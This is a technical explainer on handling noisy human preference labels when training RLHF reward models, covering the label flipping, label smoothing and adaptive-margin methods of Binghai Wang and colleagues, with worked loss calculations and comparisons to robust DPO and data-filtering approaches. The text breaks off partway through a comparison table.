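# Label flipping, label smoothing and adaptive margins for noisy preference data: the methods of Binghai Wang and colleagues

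## Noisy preference labels and how preference strength is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give replies that people prefer. People compare pairs of replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to score well under the reward model. The comparisons are noisy because some carry the wrong label and many others are between replies that are about equally good. Label flipping, label smoothing and adaptive margins are changes to reward model training meant to limit the damage from this noise without discarding any comparisons.

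Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested label flipping, label smoothing and adaptive margins in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, a technical report from Fudan University in Shanghai. Binghai Wang is listed first among four lead authors who contributed equally and appear in random order. Half of the report covers a separate problem, how reward models perform on unfamiliar text. The other half, on data, became a conference paper that November, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which revised the method and added experiments on summarization. It appeared in Findings of EMNLP, a publication of a large language-processing conference, and is called "the Findings paper" below. In both papers, all three methods depend on an estimate of how strongly the evidence favours one reply over the other.

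### The pipeline and its loss

RLHF has three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers. Next, they sample two replies to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. The prompt, the better reply (the chosen response) and the other reply (the rejected response) form a preference pair. They use these pairs to train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, to score chosen responses above rejected ones. Finally, the algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model so that its replies get higher scores, usually minus a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

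The reward model's loss is based on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The score gap d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers the chosen response is σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Training minimises −log σ(d), averaged over all pairs.

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 1.5 and the rejected response −0.5. The gap d is 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the labeller had clicked the wrong button, the scores would be the same, but the gap would be −2, the probability 0.12 and the loss 2.13. The slope of the loss, σ(d) − 1, would change from −0.12 to −0.88, so the mislabelled pair would produce a gradient about seven times as large as the correctly labelled one. Wrong labels therefore produce the strongest corrections to a reward model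 that has already learned the right ordering, which is why a modest share of them can do a lot of harm.

### How noisy the labels are

The main dataset in both papers is HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless"), about 170,000 comparisons from Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was collected. Crowd workers chatted with Anthropic's models and picked one of two replies at each turn. In one task they picked the more helpful reply. In the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so the dataset marks the other reply as chosen. Anthropic largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not screen them on the quality of their labels. The workers also rated how strongly they preferred a reply, but Bai and colleagues used that rating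 only to drop the weakest preferences and gave every remaining comparison equal weight. Wang and colleagues therefore had to reconstruct preference strength from labels that show only which reply was preferred, even though the workers had originally rated it.

Wang and colleagues cite two agreement rates as evidence of noise. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That figure comes from about 320 examples, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic suspected were a poor sample because their reward models also scored several points lower on them than on the full test set. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI called this rate "quite high", and a separate group of labellers who had produced none of the training data agreed with each other 77.3% of the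 time.

Both figures measure agreement, not error. If every pair has a right answer and two labellers each miss it independently with probability e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 72.6% then implies that each labeller is wrong about 16% of the time, and agreement of 63% implies about 25%. But if the researchers were always right, the crowd workers' error rate would be 37%. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone which estimate is closer to the truth.

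A more basic difficulty is that many pairs have no right answer. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, noted that labellers who understand the task in the same way and try to be consistent still disagree a good deal about similar outputs. In Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Taking the majority label of three people raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, so averaging removed some of the noise.

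In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), Yeh, Wang and colleagues traced most of the unreliability in HH-RLHF's low-agreement pairs to three causes: annotators applied different criteria (25%), both responses contained harmful suggestions (39%), or both contained misinformation (36%). Swapping the label fixes none of these problems. The wording of the question also contributes to disagreement. When *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked crowd workers about helpfulness and safety separately instead of asking for one overall preference, agreement rose from 61.65% to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of HH-RLHF, found quality problems and a failure to define harmlessness clearly. Much of the apparent labelling error in this dataset probably comes from asking an unclear question.

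### Ten reward models and their mean

Wang and colleagues look for bad labels in preference data using reward models trained on that same data. This can still work if most labels are right, because a reward model should then learn the majority pattern and give a negative score gap to pairs that go against it.

Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF training set, nine tenths of the data, and varied only the random order of the pairs. All their experiments started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Each of the ten models then scored both responses in every pair, giving ten score gaps per pair. The mean of these gaps, μ̂, is the preference strength, and the standard deviation shows how far they spread around it. Averaging gaps rather than raw scores matters because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when a constant is added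 to all of a model's scores for a given prompt, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding*. Raw scores from different models are therefore not comparable, but subtraction cancels the constant.

The report prints three examples:

- A user asks how to study for a test efficiently. The chosen response is "That's a tough one." The rejected response is a paragraph of sensible advice. The mean gap is −5.86, with a standard deviation of 0.75.
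- A user wants an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running, the other what kind of program. The mean gap is 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22.
- A user asks for a singer's home address. The chosen response refuses and the rejected one supplies an address. The mean gap is 9.16, with a standard deviation of 0.99.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these means correspond to probabilities of about 0.3%, 50% and 99.99% that the label is right. The standard deviations show whether the ten models agreed. As Wang and colleagues define the standard deviation, none of ten numbers can lie more than three standard deviations from their mean. So all ten models must have scored the study advice above "That's a tough one", and all ten must have scored the refusal above the address. For the running routine, similar arithmetic shows that some models scored one response higher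 and some the other.

When Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs by mean gap into twenty groups, the standard deviation was flat across the middle groups and higher at both ends. They took this to mean that the models do not readily agree on very strong preferences and very bad errors. The printed examples suggest a milder reading, that the models' gaps at the extremes differ in size but hardly at all in sign.

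About 25% of the HH-RLHF training pairs have a mean gap below zero. In the Findings paper, Wang and colleagues report about 15% for OpenAI's summarization data and infer that it contains less noise. A pair falls below zero whenever the ten models, averaged, rank the responses against the label, so these percentages measure how often the ensemble disagrees with its own training labels. They include bad predictions as well as bad labels, and reward models make many bad predictions on this kind of data. The largest reward model that Eisenstein and colleagues trained matched 71.5% of held-out labels on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 79.5% on the summarization data. Agreement is again higher on the summarization data, which an easier task would explain as well as cleaner labels would.

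There is also a bias in the other direction, because the ten models score pairs they have already seen, and training pushes up the gap on every seen pair, whether its label is right or wrong. Some mislabelled pairs will therefore have a positive gap only because the models were trained on them. This effect is probably small if the models saw each pair only once, as the report's training settings indicate. In the report's training curves, accuracy on training and validation data rises almost equally during the first pass and diverges only later. Wang and colleagues reasonably point out that a pair whose gap is still negative after training deserves suspicion.

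### Agreement with GPT-4

Wang and colleagues checked the measure by having GPT-4 label the validation set, about 17,000 pairs on which the ten models had not trained. They sorted these pairs by preference strength, divided them into groups of 500, and calculated how often GPT-4's choice matched the crowd workers' original label. The match rate rose with preference strength, from 0.164 in the lowest group to 0.544 in the group with strength nearest zero and 0.956 in the highest group.

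This is the best evidence for the measure. In the lowest group, GPT-4 contradicted the human label in 418 of 500 cases, far more than chance would produce. The figure for the near-zero group has a sampling error of a little over two percentage points, so it is barely distinguishable from 50%, as expected for nearly tied pairs.

However, each extreme group has only 500 pairs, about 3% of the validation set, while roughly a quarter of the training pairs have a negative mean gap. Since the match rate is near one half around zero, most pairs that are only slightly negative cannot be clear labelling errors. A rule that treated every negative pair as wrong would swap many labels that are as likely to be right as wrong. The figure of 0.164 is a reason to distrust labels at the far end of the scale, but it is much weaker evidence about the rest.

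GPT-4 is also an imperfect judge of preferences. The report's appendix gives 91% agreement between GPT-4 and human annotators, against 93% among the humans, but those figures come from judging the outputs of finished models, not from relabelling HH-RLHF. Agreement was lower in *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following with four human annotations per pair. GPT-4 judges there matched human raters between about 63% and 67% of the time, depending on the setup, and human raters matched each other 67% of the time. This suggests that GPT-4's judgment is about as reliable as one more human opinion, which is useful for spotting a trend over 500 pairs but weak evidence about any single pair. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), another attempt to clean HH-RLHF, partly allowed for this by having GPT-4 relabel entries four times to find the ambiguous ones.

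### Training on one tenth at a time

Wang and colleagues also compared the effects of training on different parts of the data. They sorted the training set by preference strength, divided it into ten equal parts, trained a reward model from scratch on each part, and tested all ten models on the validation set.

Models trained on the bottom two tenths did worse than random guessing, and those trained on the next two tenths scored about 0.5. The remaining six tenths all produced useful reward models, though the top tenth did not produce the best one. Its training loss fell unusually fast while its validation loss rose, which suggests that the strongest pairs contain simple patterns that a model can learn without learning much else. Based on these results, both papers divide the data into three classes: incorrect (roughly the bottom 20%), ambiguous (20% to 40%) and normal (the rest, called "correct"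 in the Findings paper). Results on the summarization data were similar.

This result is weaker evidence of wrong labels than it seems, because the sorting itself could produce it. If many pairs in a dataset are near-ties and the labellers guessed, half of the guesses will go against whatever rule the ten models have learned, and the sorting will put those pairs at the bottom. A new model trained only on them will learn the reverse of the rule and fail on the validation set, even though nobody made a mistake. The same would happen if the bottom pairs came from a minority of workers with different but sincere standards. The experiment does show that the bottom fifth consistently contradicts the rest of the data, and that leaving it unchanged harms the model if the rest of the data is what the model should learn. This contradiction is also why retraining on the same pairs with their labels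 flipped works so well.

### Ten models with one background

The remaining doubt is whether the ensemble's ten reward models make different mistakes, since otherwise averaging them is no better than using one. They were trained on the same data, in a different order for each model, so averaging removes the effect of the order but not any error that all ten share.

Eisenstein and colleagues studied this problem by pretraining five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuning each one five times into a reward model. Reward models from the same pretrained base tended to overrate the same outputs, and ensembles that varied the base generalised better than ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning. Even the more diverse ensembles shared some errors. In one example, every member of an ensemble trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data gave a high score to a long-winded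 reply that didn't answer the question. If Wang's ten models all overrate long replies, a pair in which the worker sensibly chose a short answer over a padded one would get a strongly negative mean gap and a small standard deviation, so the standard deviation wouldn't reveal the error. GPT-4 might have the same bias, in which case the agreement check would miss the error too. However, Eisenstein's study mostly concerns outputs unlike the training data, where shared errors do the most damage. Wang and colleagues score ordinary pairs from the dataset, so the problem may be less severe for them.

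In a later benchmark, *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) reimplemented the score-gap measure with eight reward models that differed in random seed, and compared it with a majority vote of six different public reward models. They removed the pairs each method flagged, trained Llama 3 8B directly on the rest, and scored its replies with a separate reward model. On HH-RLHF, the average score was 6.00 with no cleaning, 6.33 with the score-gap measure and 7.29 with the vote, while cleaning with a single GPT-4o judge gave 6.11. The vote also had the highest average on the other three datasets, and the score-gap measure scored below no cleaning on one of them. These scores don't show directly which method finds errors better, because the methods remove different numbers of pairs and, as Yeh and Li observe, there is no ground truth yet for which labels are wrong. Still, the results favour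 using different models over repeated runs of the same one.

According to the project page, *MOSS-RLHF* (2023), Wang and colleagues released their annotated copy of HH-RLHF on 15 January 2024, three days after the report. The *Dataset Card for hh-rlhf-strength-cleaned* lists 151,000 training pairs and 17,000 validation pairs, with the mean gap, the standard deviation and every model's separate scores for each pair. Readers can therefore count the models' votes or try other cut-offs. GPT-4's labels cover only the validation pairs, with a few missing, so readers can't use them to check the training pairs, whose labels the remedies change.

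## Flipping and smoothing labels that are probably wrong

To flip labels, Wang and colleagues sort the training pairs by preference strength, choose a cut-off, and swap the chosen and rejected responses in every pair below it. They then train the reward model on the edited data with the ordinary loss. Label smoothing is a milder change that replaces a fully certain label with a probability, so training stops widening the score gap once it reaches a set size.

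### When flipping pays

Flipping a group of pairs corrects the wrong labels and spoils the right ones, so it helps only when more than half of the labels are wrong. If GPT-4's choices count as right, flipping the 500 validation pairs with the lowest strength would raise agreement from 0.164 to 0.836, correcting 418 labels and spoiling 82. Flipping the 500 pairs with strength nearest zero would lower agreement from 0.544 to 0.456, correcting 228 and spoiling 272. The strength below which flipping helps is therefore probably negative.

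Wang and colleagues chose cautious cut-offs for their full training runs. They flipped the lowest 10% of HH-RLHF, about 15,000 pairs, and the lowest 5% of the summarization data, each fewer than half of the pairs with a negative mean gap. Even so, the lowest tenth includes many pairs besides those whose labels GPT-4 contradicted most. A tenth of the validation set is about 1,700 pairs, and agreement with GPT-4 rises with preference strength, so probably more than 16% of the labels in that tenth are right.

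### Training on flipped labels

Wang and colleagues flipped every label in the lowest tenth of the data and in the next tenth, then retrained reward models on each. These models did about as well as models trained on normal data, whereas without the flipping they had done worse than chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the wrongly labelled pairs still contain useful information about preferences.

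The result with flipped labels adds less evidence than it seems to. A reward model's last layer is linear, so reversing the sign of that layer reverses every score. Training on a set with all its labels swapped is therefore equivalent to training on the original labels and then reversing the scores, apart from the random starting weights. If a model ranks 40% of validation pairs correctly, reversing its scores makes it rank 60% correctly. Since the original labels had produced models worse than chance, flipping them was almost certain to produce models better than chance.

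The runs on the full dataset are more informative because they edit only the lowest tenth. Both flipping and smoothing made validation accuracy rise faster and then hold steady, while the unedited baseline's accuracy declined later in training. Wang and colleagues also tracked the probabilities that the reward model assigned to the labels. With the lowest tenth flipped, nearly all of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1 by about step 5,000, roughly one pass through the data. The baseline took until about step 10,000, roughly two passes.

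Faster convergence doesn't show that the flipped labels were wrong, because removing contradictions makes any dataset easier to fit. A breakdown of the validation set by preference strength is better evidence. Compared with the baseline, the models trained with flipping or smoothing fitted the low-strength labels less closely and did better on the normal pairs. However, which pairs counted as normal depended on the same ten reward models.

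### The smoothed loss

For a pair with score gap d, the smoothed loss is

−(1 − α) log σ(d) − α log σ(−d),

where α is the weight on the reversed label. With α = 0 this is the ordinary loss. With α = 1 only −log σ(−d) remains, which is the ordinary loss for the swapped pair, so flipping is the extreme case of smoothing.

The derivative of −log σ(d) is σ(d) − 1, and the derivative of −log σ(−d) is σ(d). Weighting them by 1 − α and α gives the slope of the smoothed loss:

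(1 − α)(σ(d) − 1) + ασ(d) = σ(d) − (1 − α).

Training widens the gap while this slope is negative and narrows it while the slope is positive. The slope is zero when σ(d) = 1 − α, which means d = ln((1 − α)/α). With α = 0.05 the gap settles at 2.94, and with α = 0.2 it settles at 1.39. The slope of the ordinary loss never reaches zero, so the gap can keep growing as long as training continues. If α is above 0.5, the gap settles at a negative value and the reward model learns to give the higher score to the response that the worker rejected.

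A small α therefore limits confidence but doesn't correct wrong labels. If the reward model already ranks a mislabelled pair correctly, with a gap of −2, the slope is −0.88 with the ordinary loss, −0.83 with α = 0.05 and −0.68 with α = 0.2. All three slopes push the model towards the wrong label. With α = 1 the slope is +0.12, and training moves the gap a little further in the right direction.

One can estimate a suitable α from the agreement figures. If a share q of the labels in a group is right and the reward model can't distinguish them from the wrong ones, the average loss on the group is lowest when the model gives each label probability q. For the 500 pairs with the lowest strength, the best values are therefore α = 0.836 and a reward gap of −1.63. Flipping pushes the gap too far below zero because it treats every reversed label as certain.

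### Two meanings of α

In the Findings paper, Wang and colleagues define α inconsistently. In Equation 5, for label smoothing, α is the weight on the reversed label, as above. In Equation 7, for the method that combines smoothing with the margin, it is the weight on the stated label. They report smoothing experiments with particular values of α without specifying which definition applies, and the choice reverses the sign of the target gap.

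| Pairs smoothed | α | Target gap if α is on the reversed label | Target gap if α is on the stated label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10%, within the full dataset | 0.05 | 2.94 | −2.94 |
| Lowest 10%, within the full dataset | 0.2 | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| Lowest 10% alone, after flipping | 0.05 | 2.94 | −2.94 |
| Strongest 10% alone | 0.8 | −1.39 | 1.39 |

α cannot be the weight on the same label in every row. For the strongest pairs, α = 0.8 must be on the stated label, because a reward model trained with that weight on the reversed label would learn to prefer the rejected responses, and the model's validation accuracy stayed above 60%. For the lowest tenth after flipping, α = 0.05 must be on the reversed label. If it were on the stated label, smoothing would undo the flip and push accuracy below chance, but Wang and colleagues report that smoothing improved the model.

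The runs on the full dataset are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues describe the soft labels as "correcting" the wrong ones, and their effect resembled that of flipping, which suggests that α was the weight on the stated label. If α was instead the weight on the opposite label, a value of 0.05 would weaken the push towards a wrong label with a gap of −2 by only about 6%, which seems too little to explain a clear benefit. The team released its reward model training code through *MOSS-RLHF* in January 2024, ten months before the Findings paper gave these values, so the code may not match the runs. Anyone reusing the settings should choose a target gap first and work back to α.

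### Assuming one error rate for all labels

Another approach, developed for direct preference optimization (DPO), corrects the loss without trying to find the wrong labels. DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but scores a response by how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the starting model was.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same probability ε of being wrong, that ε is below one half, and that the developer knows it. Their robust loss is

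[−(1 − ε) log σ(d) + ε log σ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε).

The slope of the robust loss is σ(d) − 1 − ε/(1 − 2ε), the same as that of the smoothed loss with a negative α. Smoothing weakens the push towards every label, whereas the robust loss strengthens it, even for wrong labels, so the right labels have to outweigh the wrong ones. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the model scores the truly better response 2 points higher. A right label pushes the gap wider with strength 0.45, and a wrong label pushes it narrower with strength 1.21. The average push is 0.8 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 1.21, or about 0.12, the same as with clean labels.

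The method needs no extra models, but it does need a value for ε, the fraction of labels that are wrong, which Chowdhury and colleagues tune by cross-validation. For a simplified class of models, they show that reaching a given quality takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as with clean labels, or 4 times as many if a quarter of the labels are wrong and 25 times as many if 40% are.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the robust loss by having GPT-2 Large complete film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true judge of quality. They flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO had a mean reward of 0.88. Smoothing lowered this to 0.83, while robust DPO reached 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. On the same task, they also trained separate reward models and ran PPO, which is closer to Wang's setting. Here smoothing the reward model's loss raised the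 mean reward from 0.78 to 0.87, and the robust loss raised it to 0.94, compared with 0.99 on clean labels.

In these tests, Chowdhury and colleagues smooth every pair equally, whereas Wang and colleagues smooth only selected pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the two losses as exactly the same. The formula is the same, but because the smoothing is applied differently, a poor result for uniform smoothing isn't direct evidence against smoothing selected pairs.

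The random flips also favour the robust loss, because they satisfy its main assumption. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the same kind of noise and calls it a standard protocol. Real errors are probably less uniform, since OpenAI's labellers agreed less often on harder summarization comparisons. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) trains on judgments about which of two preferences is stronger. It simulates mistakes that become more likely as the two preferences get closer in strength, and calls this more realistic than uniform noise.

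Wang and colleagues tried standard noise-correction methods but set them aside because most ignore the content of each example. They report no results for these methods. Their agreement figures can't show whether labeling errors are uniform, because the strength of a pair is measured relative to its label. Sorting by strength would therefore put wrong labels at the bottom even if the errors were random.

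### Estimating an error rate for each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability ε for each pair instead of using a uniform rate. A small logistic regression predicts ε from the responses' lengths, their likelihood under the language model, and the gap between their scores. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of seeing the stated label, (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), where p = σ(d) is the model's probability that the label is correct.

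When the estimate ε is 0, this is ordinary DPO, which uses the label as given. At ε = 0.5 the slope is zero, so the pair has no influence, and above 0.5 training moves towards the reversed label. The loss also reduces the influence of labels that contradict a confident model. For a mislabelled pair with a gap of −2 and ε = 0.2, the push towards the wrong label is 0.23, compared with 0.68 with smoothing and 1.21 with the robust loss. But a correct label has equally little influence when the model is confidently mistaken.

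Xu and colleagues compared the losses under controlled noise. The table gives the accuracy of Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on clean test pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses.

| Training labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Uniform smoothing | Robust DPO | Flip probability per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
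| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

Uniform smoothing barely helps, and at 40% noise the robust loss does worse than no correction. The noise hardly affects the new method, but the test suits it unusually well. Xu and colleagues generated the noise with a logistic model of the same type as the method's estimator and flipped every pair whose simulated flip probability exceeded 0.8. They restricted the estimator to length features, so it couldn't copy the noise model exactly, but the flips still followed the kind of regular pattern it was built to find. Mistakes by tired or careless workers may not follow such a pattern.

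The differences were also smaller when another AI model judged the generated text. With 40% of the labels flipped, the win rate against the starting model was 64% for ordinary DPO, 67% with smoothing, 58% with the robust loss and 70% with the new method. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, the new method won 68.5% of comparisons with the same noise, while the other three methods each won about 56%.

The per-pair method doesn't need a known error rate or an ensemble, and Xu and colleagues say it uses about as much compute as ordinary DPO. But it needs a sensible initial estimate of which pairs are flipped. In a test with 20% of pairs flipped, on a version of HH-RLHF with clearer contrasts between responses, adding an initial phase to train the flip estimator raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%.

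### Discarding pairs instead of correcting them

Lin, Lu and colleagues (*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, 2025) train one reward model on all the data, use it to score every pair, and keep the pairs with the largest score gaps. This requires a threshold and one extra reward model, whereas Wang's measure requires ten. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the compute their ensemble needs but note that each dataset needs scoring only once. They also suggest training small add-on modules instead of ten full models.

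Lin and colleagues tested the filter on HH-RLHF by training language models with PPO and having GPT-4 compare their replies with the chosen responses in the dataset. For Llama 2 7B, the win rate rose from 80.1% with all the data to 89.8% with the 60% that the filter kept. For Mistral 7B, it rose from 64.3% to 75.0% when the filter kept half of the data. Both filtered results are the best from several thresholds, so they probably overstate the gain from a threshold fixed in advance.

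In the controls trained on randomly chosen subsets, Llama 2 reached 80.5% with 40% of the data and Mistral reached 68.8% with 60%, so neither did worse for training on less. These results suggest that part of HH-RLHF is unnecessary, although Wang and colleagues present flipping and smoothing as ways to make full use of the dataset.

Lin and colleagues define their measure as the absolute size of the gap. A filter on absolute size would keep the mislabelled pair about studying for a test, because its gap is large but negative. Lin and colleagues may have used signed gaps in practice, since they mention that keeping the lowest-scoring pairs first produced reward models with accuracy below 50%. Training on near-ties alone should give about 50%, while training on pairs with strongly negative gaps would give less.

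A later method, from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), also leaves out suspicious data. It matches a fixed share of the ratings to the model's predictions and ignores ratings that conflict with those of similar texts. The best share is roughly one minus the error rate, so the developer again needs a rough estimate of that rate.

Pan and colleagues flipped some of the labels in three datasets and compared their method with 15 other noise-handling methods. On HelpSteer, a set of human ratings, the mean squared error was 0.083 with no correction, 0.080 with a standard loss correction, 0.073 with a variant of label smoothing and 0.063 with their method. The order was the same on the other two datasets. These models were small networks on top of frozen text representations and learned from ratings of single responses, so the ranking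 may not hold for reward models trained on pairs.

### Whether the wrong labels can be found

Wang and colleagues say that flipping and smoothing work "provided that you can accurately identify noisy preference data". Their evidence suggests that this is possible at the very bottom of the ranking but not near zero, where preference strength doesn't indicate which labels are wrong. If most real mistakes occur on close comparisons, flipping will miss most of them, although a wrong label on a near-tie does less harm.

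Automatic tools give different estimates of how many labels are suspect. The mean gap is negative for about 25% of HH-RLHF pairs, whereas Pan and colleagues found that Cleanlab, a tool for detecting label errors, flagged 39% of the dataset's individual responses. A chosen response can be poor and still be better than the alternative, so a tool that judges each response separately will flag many comparisons that the worker got right.

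Flipping is also riskier than discarding when it is uncertain which labels are wrong. Among the 500 lowest-scoring pairs, wrong labels outnumber right ones by 336, again taking GPT-4 as the standard. Discarding these pairs removes that imbalance, and flipping them leaves 336 more right labels than wrong. But among the 500 pairs with scores nearest zero, right labels outnumber wrong ones by 44, so discarding loses that surplus and flipping leaves 44 more wrong labels than right. If a low score reflects a worker's sincere but unusual standards, flipping also trains the reward model on the opposite of what that person chose.

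Wang and colleagues tried leaving out the weakest pairs by training reward models on growing shares of the data, starting with the strongest preferences. Validation accuracy didn't fall later in training as long as the set contained no wrong labels. They report the same stability for flipping. They don't directly compare flipping the lowest tenth with leaving it out, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of flipping comes from the reversed labels and how much from no longer training on the original ones.

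## The adaptive margin and its combination with soft labels

Flipping and smoothing change the label, whereas an adaptive margin keeps the label and changes the target score gap in training, making it larger for stronger preferences.

The adaptive margin comes from Meta, whose researchers used it in 2023 to train the helpfulness reward model for the chat version of Llama 2. Annotators picked the better of two responses and rated how much better it was on a four-step scale. The researchers turned each rating into a number m and trained on the loss −log σ(d − m). With m = 3, a pair with a score gap d of 3 has the same loss as a pair with a gap of 0 under the ordinary loss, so training keeps widening a gap that would otherwise be large enough.

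Meta's researchers tried two sets of margins and measured accuracy (in %) on their own helpfulness test data:

| Margin, from strongest to weakest rating | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

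The margin added about half a point on average and up to 1.6 points on the clearest pairs. The larger margins did slightly worse than no margin on the near-ties and also pushed the scores towards two extremes. Meta's researchers warned that PPO can be sensitive to such a change.

### A margin from ten reward models

HH-RLHF comes without usable strength ratings, so Wang and colleagues replace the rating with μ̂, the mean score gap over their ten reward models. Their loss is

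−log σ(d − μ̂).

Both papers by Wang and colleagues print the loss differently, as −[log σ(d) − μ̂], with the margin outside the logarithm. The ten models fix μ̂ before training starts, so in that position it would only add a constant to the loss and would not change its gradient. This is almost certainly a misprint, since Wang and colleagues credit the idea to Llama 2 and explain in the Findings paper that a larger margin produces a larger loss and so a wider gap.

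The slope of the intended loss is σ(d − μ̂) − 1. If the new reward model currently scores a pair with a gap of 1, training without a margin pushes the gap wider with strength 0.27. The strength rises to 0.88 with μ̂ = 3 and drops to 0.001 with μ̂ = −5.86, the value for the pair about studying for a test.

Wang's margin differs from Llama 2's in the last case. A human rating is never negative, because it describes how much the annotator preferred the response they picked. An estimate from other models is negative when they score the other response higher. A negative margin weakens the push towards the label but never reverses it, because σ(d − μ̂) is always below 1. If the new model has learned to score the sensible study advice 2 points above "That's a tough one", the ordinary loss pushes it towards the wrong label with strength 0.88 and the margin loss with strength 0.02. If the model goes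 further and reaches the ensemble's gap of −5.86, the margin loss pushes with strength 0.5. This fits Wang and colleagues' remark that the margin "does not avoid learning from noisy data", so accuracy may still slip late in training.

With the margin, the push is 0.5 on every pair once the new model's gap equals μ̂. Under the ordinary loss, the same gaps would give a push of 0.997 on the study pair, 0.50 on the pair about a running routine and 0.0001 on the pair about a singer's address. The margin therefore moves weight away from labels that contradict the ensemble and towards strong preferences, which would by then get almost no push from the ordinary loss.

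### Larger gaps in the same order

One can also ask where training with the margin ends up. Suppose the ten models prefer one response by s points, and a share q of the labels on similar pairs agree with them. Let g be the new model's gap in favour of that response. A label that agrees has gap g and margin s. A label that disagrees has gap −g and margin −s. The average loss is

−q log σ(g − s) − (1 − q) log σ(s − g),

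which is lowest at g = s + ln(q/(1 − q)). If the ensemble is well calibrated, meaning that q = σ(s), the logarithm equals s and the best gap is 2s.

So in the ideal case the margin doubles every gap in reward and leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. The doubling is consistent with the more extreme scores that Meta's researchers saw. Because the ranking stays the same, any gain in accuracy has to come from the course of training, such as the shift in weight between pairs, or from a badly calibrated ensemble. The doubling still matters for PPO, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

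The margin is closely related to label smoothing. The loss with the margin has the same slope as the smoothed loss when α = σ(d − μ̂) − σ(d), where α is the weight on the reversed label. At a gap of 1, α is 0.27 for the study pair and −0.61 for a pair with μ̂ = 3. A negative margin therefore acts like smoothing and a positive margin has the opposite effect, with a strength that varies with the gap. The robust loss of Chowdhury and colleagues also uses a negative α. γ-PO, a method published in June 2025, also links margins to dynamic label smoothing.

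### Two combinations with different behaviour

Since the margin cannot reverse a wrong label, Wang and colleagues combined it with methods that can. The simplest combination flips the lowest-strength labels and then adds the margin. The other two both use soft labels and have similar names, but they train the reward model towards different gaps.

The "Soft Label + Margin" method in the January report smooths the labels of pairs with negative strength and adds the margin to all pairs. If the smoothed loss uses d − μ̂ in place of d, the gap on a smoothed pair settles at μ̂ + ln((1 − α)/α), which is 2.94 above μ̂ when α = 0.05. The study pair would settle at −2.92, which puts the good advice ahead. A pair with μ̂ = −1 would settle at +1.94, in line with its original label. The combination would then reverse only the labels of pairs with μ̂ below −2.94 and limit the gap on the other smoothed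 pairs. Neither smoothing nor the margin does this alone at that value of α.

The Findings paper replaces this with label smoothing using adaptive margin (LSAM). Here σ(μ̂) becomes the soft label for every pair, and the loss is

−σ(μ̂) log σ(d) − (1 − σ(μ̂)) log σ(−d).

The slope of the loss is σ(d) − σ(μ̂), which is zero at d = μ̂, so the target for the gap d is the ensemble's mean gap μ̂. Despite its name, LSAM does not subtract a margin from the gap. It trains one reward model to reproduce the average of ten, which is known as distillation.

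The losses behave differently on a pair with a current gap of 1. A positive number means training widens the gap in favour of the chosen response, and a negative number means training narrows it.

| Preference strength μ̂ | Ordinary loss | Margin | LSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
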